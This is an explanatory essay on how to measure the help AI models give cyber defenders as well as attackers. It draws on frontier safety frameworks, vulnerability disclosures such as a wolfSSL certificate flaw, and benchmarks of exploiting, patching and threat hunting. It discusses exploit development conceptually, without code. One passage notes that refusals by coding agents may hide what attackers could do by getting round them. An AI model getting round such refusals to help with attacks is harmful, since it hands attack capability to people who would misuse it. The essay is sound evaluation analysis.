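# Measuring how much AI models help defenders as well as attackers

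## What is defensive uplift, and how does it differ from offensive uplift?

Defensive uplift is how much an AI model changes people's success at preventing, detecting, repairing or recovering from harm, compared with the best they could do without it. Offensive uplift is the same quantity for people trying to cause harm. Both groups often use the same model, but AI developers checking a new model for danger mostly ask how much it would help an attacker. A net assessment measures both kinds of uplift and states their combined effect on expected harm.

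One example is a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that other programs use to encrypt connections and check websites' identities. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's effort to secure widely used software with its own models. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, found a mistake in how wolfSSL checks certificates, the digital credentials that prove who runs a website. The model also built a working attack that a criminal could have used to put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

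Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the entry for this flaw in a public ledger, shows that Anthropic reported it to wolfSSL on 26 March 2026 and that wolfSSL released a corrected version on 8 April. Anthropic's report contained instructions for the forgery, followed by a suggested fix with corrected code. A wolfSSL developer could use the instructions to confirm the flaw and the suggested fix to close it, while a criminal with the same model would have needed only the instructions.

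In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software meant to remove it. Maintainers look after a software project and decide which reports and patches to accept. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers don't yet know about. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm AISLE using the word in this sense for twelve flaws that its AI system found in OpenSSL, a cryptography library. By this definition, the wolfSSL flaw stopped being a zero-day on 26 March, thirteen days before anyone could install the patch.

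A patch protects only the people who install it, and once it is released, attackers can use it to find the flaw. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, relays a claim by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at roughly $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs such cases, relays a report from a maintainer of the OCaml programming language that the language's website began receiving probes about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion.

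### Uplift as a comparison

An uplift figure means little without a stated baseline, which is what people would have used instead of the model. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for more than thirty governments and international bodies, describes uplift studies as comparisons of how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone. This description applies to defenders as well as attackers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses a narrower term, "harmful capability uplift", for the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm.

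Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If *p*₀ is the share of attempts that succeed with the baseline tools and *p*₁ is the share that succeed with the model, the difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points, and the ratio is *p*₁ / *p*₀. The choice can change which side seems to have gained more. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model raises the share of attempts in which attackers break into a test network from 2% to 10%, and raises the share of break-ins that defenders catch before any damage from 60% to 80%. Defenders gain more when measured by the difference (20 percentage points versus 8), but attackers gain more when measured by the ratio (5 versus about 1.3).

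| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2% | 10% | +8 points | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| Defenders | 60% | 80% | +20 points | 1.33 | 0.50 |

The difference in successes shows a larger gain for defenders, but the ratio shows a much larger gain for attackers. A defender might fairly object that defense should be judged by its failures, which the model has halved.

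In a thousand attempts without the model, attackers break in 20 times and defenders miss 8 of those break-ins. With the model, attackers break in 100 times and defenders miss 20. Damaging break-ins rise by a factor of 2.5, which is the attackers' ratio of successes (5.0) multiplied by the defenders' ratio of failures (0.50). This calculation assumes that attackers try equally often in both cases and that defenders catch every kind of break-in equally well, and neither assumption is safe outside an example. It shows that harm can increase even when defenders' success rate rises by more percentage points than attackers' does.

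The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without the model, which can easily happen if the task is hard and the participants are novices. The difference can't be large when the success rate without the model is already high. A team that already catches 95% of intrusions can gain at most five percentage points, however good the model is.

Uplift depends on the baseline. If the attackers in the example could already reach 9% with last year's model, the new model's uplift is one percentage point rather than eight. Defenders also have older tools, such as fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of altered inputs to software and check for crashes. A trial that compares a model with only a text editor would therefore overstate the model's uplift.

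wolfSSL's own release notes give a feel for how hard the baseline is to pin down in practice. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, reposted them to a public security mailing list (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The release fixed 21 vulnerabilities. For eight of them the maintainers thanked either an Anthropic researcher or Calif.io, a security firm that had worked with Claude. The credits for the other thirteen, several of them rated high severity, mention no AI model at all. People were evidently finding serious flaws in the same library at the same time, by other means or with help they did not report. The uplift from Claude is therefore smaller than eight if someone else would soon have found some of the eight, and the release notes cannot settle whether someone would have.

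### Capability, uplift and outcome

Discussions of these cases often confuse capability, uplift and outcome. Capability is what a model does in a test, uplift is what a user gains from having the model, and outcome is whether harm in the world rises or falls. Evidence about capability is often weak evidence about uplift, as is evidence about uplift for outcome.

The gap between capability and uplift is clearest in biology. As evidence of capability, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But early trials that measured how much AI models improved people's performance on weapons-relevant tasks found small effects or none, mostly too small to distinguish from chance. A later trial found that people with a model did substantially better than people with internet access alone. The early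 trials had few and possibly unrepresentative participants and used models that were soon outdated, so they offer little reassurance about current systems. Even a large uplift in such a trial would not show that an attacker would succeed, because the attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

For defenders too, there is a gap between uplift and outcome. On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz, working with AI models that included Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, found a vulnerability in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Within two days they had confirmed that an outsider could use it to run code on sites built with Drupal and WordPress. According to the firm's timeline, which Willison reproduces, Wiz reported its findings to the PHP team on 24 August, the team acknowledged them on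 21 September, and it released patched versions on 21 October. By then details had leaked, and exploits had been circulating since the night before. If the models sped up the researchers in August, the effect on harm still depended on the four-week wait for a reply, the broken embargo and how quickly website owners updated.

wolfSSL took 13 days from report to patch and PHP took 58. For wolfSSL, too, the outcome remains unclear. The ledger's timeline ends with the publication of the report on 2 June, and the number of devices that still run the old code would be the more telling figure.

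### Why misuse thresholds cover only offence

Large AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks as their models improve. Each framework sets thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger precautions. OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's for weapons, describe models that can help attackers or carry out attacks themselves. Both companies have also set thresholds for models that speed up AI research, which is a separate concern.

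OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High for biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with basic relevant training) who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This is a full uplift threshold because it specifies a user, a task and a baseline. A model is High for cyber if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", but with no user or baseline specified, this is a capability threshold. Anthropic also refers to uplift in a threshold it added in March 2025, for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

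OpenAI's framework defines its cyber category as the ability to assist with both "cyberdefense and cyberoffense", and its stated concern is that a High model may upset the balance between them. That balance is how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount, but the High threshold covers only offense. A model that was excellent at writing patches would not reach the threshold if it was very poor at writing exploits, and if it was excellent at both, its patches would not count.

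The thresholds consider only offensive uplift because they are meant as warnings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle behind the company's original 2023 policy as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of dangerous ability, the company should bring in stricter safeguards. OpenAI tracks only abilities that could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Defensive benefits don't change whether such a warning is needed. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the company needs safeguards on that help, no matter how much the same model might speed up vaccine development.

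Readers can be misled if they take the warning as a verdict on the whole model. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few customers it had vetted access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model had helped develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company also said it had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches. The framework's 2025 text gives readers some idea of how alarming the exploits are, but it has no scale for rating the patches.

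*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. The review's method calls for companies to express that risk as a probability and severity of harm. Without such a figure, companies have nothing from which to subtract the harm that defenders prevent. The frameworks may change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

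### Where evidence about defence comes from

Evidence on defensive uplift comes from benchmarks, contests, trials with people and field records. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, shows cheaply whether one model does a defined job better than another, but it involves no user. Bengio and colleagues warn that scores are too high when a model has trained on the test data and too low when testers fail to draw out its full ability. In contests, rival systems work on the same targets with the same time limit. This is a harder test of capability, though the organisers choose the targets and may plant the flaws themselves. Of the four, only trials in which people do the same work with and without a model measure uplift directly, but they are expensive, often small and quickly out of date. Field records, such as counts of patches released or frauds stopped, come closest to measuring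 outcomes, but they usually lack a comparison group, so a change may have a cause other than AI.

How much researchers can learn from these sources depends on the domain. In cybersecurity, attack and defence share much of their work. Finding a vulnerability is a dual-use capability, meaning that it helps both sides, and the wolfSSL report contained information useful for both exploiting the flaw and fixing it. Researchers can therefore learn something about both kinds of uplift from a single test, up to the point where the attacker writes an exploit and the defender has to write, test and distribute a patch.

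In biology, an attacker has to acquire or build a pathogen, while defenders screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, and develop vaccines and antivirals. These tasks differ enough that a score on one side's is at best indirect evidence about the other's. Laws and treaties also limit what researchers may test on the offensive side, so researchers often substitute harmless procedures such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

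Fraud differs again because it targets a person's judgement. A criminal uses AI to produce a convincing message or voice, and a bank or its customer has to recognise the deception in time. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Nobody outside the bank knows how often its staff would have caught such a transfer unaided, so the case is not yet a measurement of uplift. Bengio and colleagues also find that systematic data on how common AI-assisted scams are remain limited.

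## Why is defensive success harder to score than offensive success?

Benchmarks, contests and trials all need a rule for what counts as success. For attack, the rule can be simple. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a target system, and anyone who submits the right string has solved the challenge. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested AI models on Cybench, a set of 39 such challenges from four security competitions. A program checked whether each answer contained the flag, so nobody had to judge how the model found it.

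Defence can rarely be scored by such a simple rule, partly because safety is logically harder to prove than vulnerability. One working exploit proves that attackers can break into a system, but proving that the system is now safe would require ruling out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program never does certain things, but the proof covers only the properties they wrote down.

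Even a long run of failed attacks doesn't show that a system is secure. Suppose testers try 300 different attacks and all of them fail. If 1% of such attacks worked, the testers would have had only a 5% chance of seeing no success (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard they can conclude that the true share is below about 1%. But if the share is only just below 1%, an attacker who tries another 300 has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. This calculation understates the attacker's chances because it treats attacks as independent random draws, while real attackers choose the ones they expect to succeed.

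Developers, like defenders, sometimes have to make claims about every case. Saying that a model cannot carry out a certain attack, for example, is a claim about every possible attempt. But a defender needs only one case to show that a model caught a particular intruder, and most defensive benchmarks consist of cases like that.

In real-world use, defensive successes are harder to count than offensive ones because a prevented breach leaves no trace. If a company installs an AI system in January and records no breach by December, the system may have stopped several attacks, nobody may have attacked, or a breach may have gone unnoticed. National figures are just as ambiguous. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*,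 notes that software makers then issued patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by September. The patches may have prevented a rise, or it may not have started yet.

### Chismon's argument

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. His NCSC blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the problems of offence are all technical and those of defence are all political. An attacker mostly faces technical questions, such as whether they have an exploit for a given vulnerability. As Martin reports the argument, the attacker gets a clear signal back (the exploit works, or the malware "calls home"), and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work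 often has no clear state that counts as success.

Defenders also act on live systems. A failed attack may not hurt the attacker, but a patch that takes down a company's VPN (the encrypted connection staff use to reach the internal network) can cause the kind of outage the defender was trying to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it. This makes defence harder to automate and also harder to score, because a fair score has to subtract the damage that the defence does, as the uptime rules of some contests between AI agents do. Scorers then have to decide how bad an outage is compared with a breach.

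How much disruption a defender should accept to prevent a breach depends on the network. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that blocking a suspicious internet address has a 1% chance of stopping a £1 million breach and a 5% chance of cutting off a legitimate service. The block then prevents £10,000 of expected loss. At a company where the service is a payment system whose outage would cost £300,000, the expected damage is £15,000, so the block is a mistake. At a company where it is a staff newsletter whose outage would cost £2,000, the expected damage is £100, so the block is right. The model, the alert and the action are the same at both companies, so whoever writes a benchmark's answer key has to decide which company it is for. An exploit for a widely used program depends much less on the network and will often work wherever people run the vulnerable version.

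Chismon proposes judging the risk of a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, to help organisations decide what to automate. In their ordinary senses, these terms refer to how many systems the action touches, how much it changes them, how much the organisation depends on them, how well anyone can foresee the result, and whether someone can undo it. He suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence (reports on what attackers are doing) for human analysts. An automatic firewall change across a hospital's network would be risky because of at least its reach and criticality.

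These criteria rate an action's risk but not its benefit, so they can't supply the missing score. They also bring back the original problem of proof, because someone has to show that a "low-risk" action really is low-risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants more research on this. Two of his examples would require proof that covers every case. One is whether AI could analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows all the routes by which clients connect to it, and the other is whether AI could examine a system's code to show which network calls it could ever make.

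Some people in the industry dispute how free attackers are. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that criminals have to keep an AI agent quiet, hide their identity and avoid leaving evidence, because they can go to prison. This seems right, and it suggests that offence looks easy to score partly because testers score the easy part, which is whether the attacker got in. A flag shows this, but it doesn't show that nobody noticed, and an attacker who hears nothing from the defenders can't be sure of that either.

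Krell's remedy is for organisations to approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways of undoing them. That could speed defenders up considerably, but it wouldn't show how much harm they had prevented. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security, replying to Chismon in the same article, reports that her company combined a testing tool with a coding agent and cut critical vulnerabilities from 10 to 0 in four runs. The zero means that testing found no more critical vulnerabilities, but other flaws may remain, and a patch can be wrong even if it passes its tests.

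### Rare attacks and false alarms

Detection ought to be easier to score, because each alarm is either right or wrong. Recall is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. A false positive is an alarm about a threat that is not there, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set one off. The trouble is that precision depends on how common attacks are, which has nothing to do with how good the detector is. If *b* is the malicious share of all events (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

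precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate might scan 100,000 entries from a network's logs, the records computers keep of their activity. If 2% of the entries are malicious, the detector raises 1,800 true alarms and 1,960 false ones. If only 0.1% are malicious, it raises 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones.

| Malicious share | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
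|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 2% | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

If an analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm, checking all the detector's alarms on the quieter network would take about 174 hours, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. Even perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%. To get precision back to about half, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of 22. Accuracy, the share of all entries that a detector classifies correctly, is an even worse measure, because this detector is 98.0% accurate on the quieter network and a detector that never raises an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

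An attacker with a long list of doubtful exploits can run them to see which work, but defenders usually need people to check their findings. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of testing frontier models in its own cyber defence, found that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them.

Defenders can sometimes change the base rate instead of the detector. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists honeytokens among the recommendations in the NCSC's November 2026 advice on AI attack tools that criminals had adopted. Honeytokens are decoys that defenders place where no legitimate user would go. Almost anyone who touches one is hostile, so even a crude alarm has high precision. The drawback is lower recall, because an intruder who never touches a decoy triggers no alarm.

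### Benchmarks of threat hunting and investigation

In threat hunting, an analyst searches logs for signs of intruders without waiting for an alarm. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on this task. Each model searched a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing recordings of real attack procedures, with the times shifted and the names disguised. With no questions or hints to guide it, the model had to write database queries, find the malicious events and submit their exact timestamps. A program compared these timestamps with an answer key derived from Sigma rules, a common format for describing suspicious log entries.

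The test used 26 attack campaigns covering 105 procedures. The researchers sorted the malicious events by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that point, such as stealing passwords. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events under every tactic, which the researchers call the minimum for unsupervised use in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. No model passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 50% on none.

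The Indian Express describes 859 runs with 11 models, which could view only ten log entries at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events on average and reported 113 of them. If those 113 were about 3.8% of the total, a typical campaign held roughly 3,000 malicious events, which fits the newspaper's statement that 1–5% of entries were malicious. Even if the model had reported every malicious event it saw, its recall would have been only about 5%. This estimate is rough because the newspaper and the paper may describe different sets of runs, but it suggests that the model had much more trouble finding malicious events than recognising them.

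The result probably understates how useful the models are. An analyst who finds one of 3,000 malicious events may already have caught the intruder, and can investigate from there. The pass mark is lenient in another respect, because it requires a minimum recall but doesn't limit false alarms. Newer versions of Claude, GPT and Kimi have come out since.

The researchers work for Simbian, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that models alone are not enough. Kumar, Simbian's chief executive, says in SecurityBrief US that models need a "sophisticated harness" (the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions). Kumar also says that Simbian has reached 95% accuracy in customers' live environments. Nobody can compare that figure with the 3.8% without the base rate and a definition of accuracy.

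Kassianik and colleagues found almost the opposite in July 2026 with a different test, Boss of the SOC version 1 (BOTS v1), a public contest from 2017 by Splunk, which makes log-search software. Contestants investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company, answering 31 questions worth 10,300 points. A wrong answer reveals a hint, and each hint reduces the points for a later right answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4%.

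The two tests differ far more than the two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and the earlier Opus 4.6. A BOTS question directs the model to a particular fact about an attack it knows happened. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers also supplied context from earlier questions. The model received a clue after a wrong answer, which doesn't happen in a real investigation. Because the material had been public for nine years, some models could answer a substantial number of questions without looking at the logs. The researchers say the absolute scores need to be checked for such contamination before anyone interprets them.

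Extra spending helped less in defence in the same study. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge lifted its Cybench score from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its limit on BOTS v1, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, lifted its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The comparison is uneven because the BOTS limit started higher. Still, one plausible explanation is that a model attacking a system can keep trying until it finds the flag, while a model searching logs has no equivalent sign of when to stop.

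Other benchmarks cover parts of a defender's work. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, and the models of the time scored far below full marks. According to *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a critique by the security firm SentinelOne, the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions with several right answers and compares scores with random guessing. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, has agents read threat reports and write detection rules, then evaluates the results against emulated attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems, for which the right answers are known. This is closer to practice because the rules have to detect attacks.

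### What narrowing the task loses

These benchmarks suggest, in reply to Chismon, that defence can have a clear success state if testers make the task narrow enough. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a system by Schwartz and colleagues that turns threat reports into candidate detection rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) breaks threat hunting into 30 tasks and 9 standard modules, and reports better results than from letting models reason freely. In the UK government's trials, models did best when they had tightly limited jobs inside a larger process, which also kept false positives under control.

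A high score on a narrow task can be misread. The 92% precision measures how well a system drafts rules from written threat reports. Attacks are rare in live logs, so even a well-drafted rule could produce mostly false alarms there. Multiple-choice tests also differ from real defensive work, because the right answer is always among the options and a wrong choice can't take down a VPN.

Narrowing a task also does part of the model's work for it. Someone has to suspect that something is wrong, decide where to look and turn the suspicion into a question. In Simbian's test, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed at the looking. According to the UK government's account, the best findings still depended heavily on human experts to break the problem down. A model that scores well on narrow tasks may therefore help a team with such experts a lot and a small firm without them only a little, a difference that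 the benchmark score doesn't show.

Narrow tests are still legitimate, since security teams divide up their own work too, and a good score on one step is fair evidence about that step. It is weaker evidence about the whole job, because errors accumulate. If an investigation takes five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Kassianik and colleagues supplied context for most BOTS questions, which limits this accumulation because a model that got an earlier question wrong can still start the next one from the right facts. An attack can involve just as many steps, but a model that submits the flag has completed all the steps it needed, so testers don't have to score them one by one.

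## Can one test score show help to both attackers and defenders?

Finding vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders, so AI developers sometimes treat a single score for finding or exploiting them as evidence about both sides. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post about Claude Sonnet 4.5, presents such scores as progress for defenders. Anthropic had asked a small research team to make Claude better at finding vulnerabilities, patching them and probing simulated networks for weaknesses, because defenders need these skills. The team avoided work that would clearly favour attackers, such as writing malware.

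Anthropic then measured the results mostly with tests of skills that are just as useful to attackers. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench with ten attempts at each, about twice the 35.9% that Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025, solved. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability in a real open-source project from a short description. Sonnet 4.5 did so 28.9% of the time with a spending limit of $2 per vulnerability. Without that limit, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with thirty attempts at each task, which cost about $45 per task. According to the post, repeated attempts better reflect "a motivated attacker or defender".

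Anthropic claims only that Claude has improved at skills defenders use, and these scores support that claim. It concedes that real defensive work is more complicated than its tests. Some of the challenges are still close to a defender's job. In one, Claude had to extract malware from recorded network traffic and decrypt it. This took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

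The post's evidence on patching is much weaker. Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to patch CyberGym's vulnerabilities, then had Claude compare the patches with ones that human developers had written. Claude judged 15% of them equivalent. The true share of correct patches may be higher, because a flaw often has several correct fixes, or lower, because Claude was grading its own work. The closest the post comes to measuring defensive uplift is a testimonial from HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. HackerOne credits Sonnet 4.5 with cutting the average time its AI agents took to process incoming reports by 44%, but doesn't describe the comparison.

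### Reflection's verdict on the balance

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a conclusion about the offence-defence balance from offensive scores. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Reflection, its developer, tested it on 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from the security firm Irregular, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and roughly half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam completed none of the firm's end-to-end attack scenarios.

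Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited", which it defines as no material shift in the offence-defence balance and no material growth in threats compared with similar open-weight models. The company also cited Beam's limited advantage over existing tools and "the benefit that open release brings to defenders".

The conclusion about attackers is reasonable. If Beam attacks no better than models that criminals can already download, releasing it gives them little extra help. Reflection acknowledges that better supporting software could raise Beam's scores, and that the challenges had no active defenders. But the tests of cyber capability don't cover patching, detection or investigation, so they can't show whether Beam helps defenders more than attackers.

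Reflection's argument that Beam helps defenders is also hard to reconcile with its argument that similar tools already exist. If attackers gain little from Beam because comparable models are available, defenders could have used those models too. Defenders would gain much more than attackers only if Beam were better at defence than its rivals, or if they had a particular reason to choose it. The challenges don't test either possibility.

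Anthropic treats a high score as good news for defenders, while Reflection treats a modest score as reassurance that its model would give attackers limited help. A developer that can choose either interpretation could present almost any result favourably.

### From a found flaw to a gain

After finding a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit that works against one target, a way to reach that target, and enough time inside it to achieve their goal. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch that removes it without breaking anything users rely on, release the patch, and get people to install it. A capture-the-flag score usually covers finding the flaw and writing an exploit for it, but none of the defender's remaining steps.

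The number of vulnerabilities also matters. Suppose a program has ten, and a model finds each with probability 0.3, independently of the others. An attacker who needs only one has a 97% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while a defender who wants to find all ten has a chance of about 0.0006% (0.3¹⁰). Even with a probability of 0.9 for each, the model would find all ten only 35% of the time.

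This contrast makes defence look more hopeless than it is, because a defender who finds nine flaws counts as a failure. It also leaves out who searches first. Suppose the defender runs the model, patches everything it finds, and installs the patches on every machine before the attacker starts. If the attacker then finds the same flaws with the same model, the attacker gains nothing. The program still has about seven vulnerabilities, but neither side knows about them.

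The result depends on how far the two sides' finds overlap. Let *q* be the probability that the defender has already fixed a flaw, given that the attacker finds it. Each flaw is then useful to the attacker with probability 0.3(1 − *q*), and the attacker's chance of having at least one is

1 − [1 − 0.3(1 − *q*)]¹⁰.

| Share of the attacker's finds already fixed (*q*) | Average number of usable flaws | Attacker's chance of having at least one |
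|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 97% |
| 30% (independent searches) | 2.1 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100% (identical finds) | 0 | 0% |

The model's score is 0.3 in every row, so a reader can't tell from it which row applies. Researchers have measured in earlier settings how often two parties find the same bug, but neither the Cybench nor the CyberGym score includes that rate.

An attacker and a defender using the same model may not find the same vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of CyberGym's projects with one attempt and in over 33% with thirty. If every attempt had found the same flaws, thirty would have done no better than one. If each attempt had carried an independent 5% chance of success on every project, thirty would have succeeded on about 79% of them. The actual overlap between attempts seems to fall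 between these extremes, probably because some projects are much easier than others. This is only a rough guide to overlap, since Anthropic counted projects rather than individual flaws.

These figures also show why the number of attempts matters. Suppose an attacker and a defender use the same model, but the defender tries each project once and the attacker tries each one thirty times. Out of 100 projects, the attacker would find new vulnerabilities in about 33 and the defender in about 5. In at least 28 of the attacker's 33, the defender would have found nothing. Thirty attempts cost about $45 per project, which is cheap for an attacker interested in one target, but a defender may have hundreds of programs to check.

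### Scoring both sides on the same systems

One way to avoid reading too much into an offensive score is to test defence on the same flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 real software systems and 40 vulnerabilities that had earned bug bounties, which organisations pay to outsiders who report flaws. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each vulnerability was the basis for three tasks, for a total of 120.

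One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a missing check let one user delete another user's project. In the Detect task, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, but no hint about the flaw, and has to write an exploit. A program runs the exploit against the original system and patched versions. If it works on the original but fails on a patched version, it must depend on the flaw that the patch removed. An exploit also counts if it breaks the system in certain other ways, such as taking down the server.

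In the Exploit task, the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to use the flaw for a set purpose, in this case deleting a particular project. In the Patch task, it gets the same description and has to fix the code. The patch passes if the researchers' exploit no longer works and their checks show that the software still functions. One agent fixed Lunary by adding a single condition to a database command.

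The researchers tested eight agents, giving each up to three attempts per task. Three were coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other five were custom agents that could only issue text commands.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Awards for patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o3-high) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $14,152 |
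| OpenAI Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $14,422 |
| Custom (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $11,285 |
| Custom (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | $4,420 |
| Custom (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | $3,832 |
| Custom (o3-high) | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | $3,216 |
| Custom (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | $4,318 |

The agents' Exploit and Patch scores are only weakly correlated, at about 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together. Eight agents are too few for a reliable estimate, especially as some share a model, but the worst at exploiting (Codex CLI with o4-mini) was joint best at patching. The supporting software also made a large difference to patching. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws when run in Codex CLI and 35% in the custom agent, while its Exploit scores in the two differed by only ten points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that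 the coding products' tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits.

Refusals may partly explain why the coding products appear stronger at defence than attack. Codex CLI refused to continue on safety grounds 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini. If many of those refusals came during Exploit tasks, the scores understate what an attacker could do by getting round the refusals. Claude Code never refused, and its gap between patching and exploiting was smaller.

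The Patch scores may be too high. The researchers usually had only one exploit per flaw to test against, and they warn that a patch could pass while leaving part of the vulnerability open or breaking something their checks missed. Anthropic's 15% for Sonnet 4.5 came from a stricter rule that gave no credit for a correct patch if it differed from the human one. The flaws and agents also differed, but a gap as large as 15% to 90% is reason to check how a test judges patches before comparing its patch score with an offensive score.

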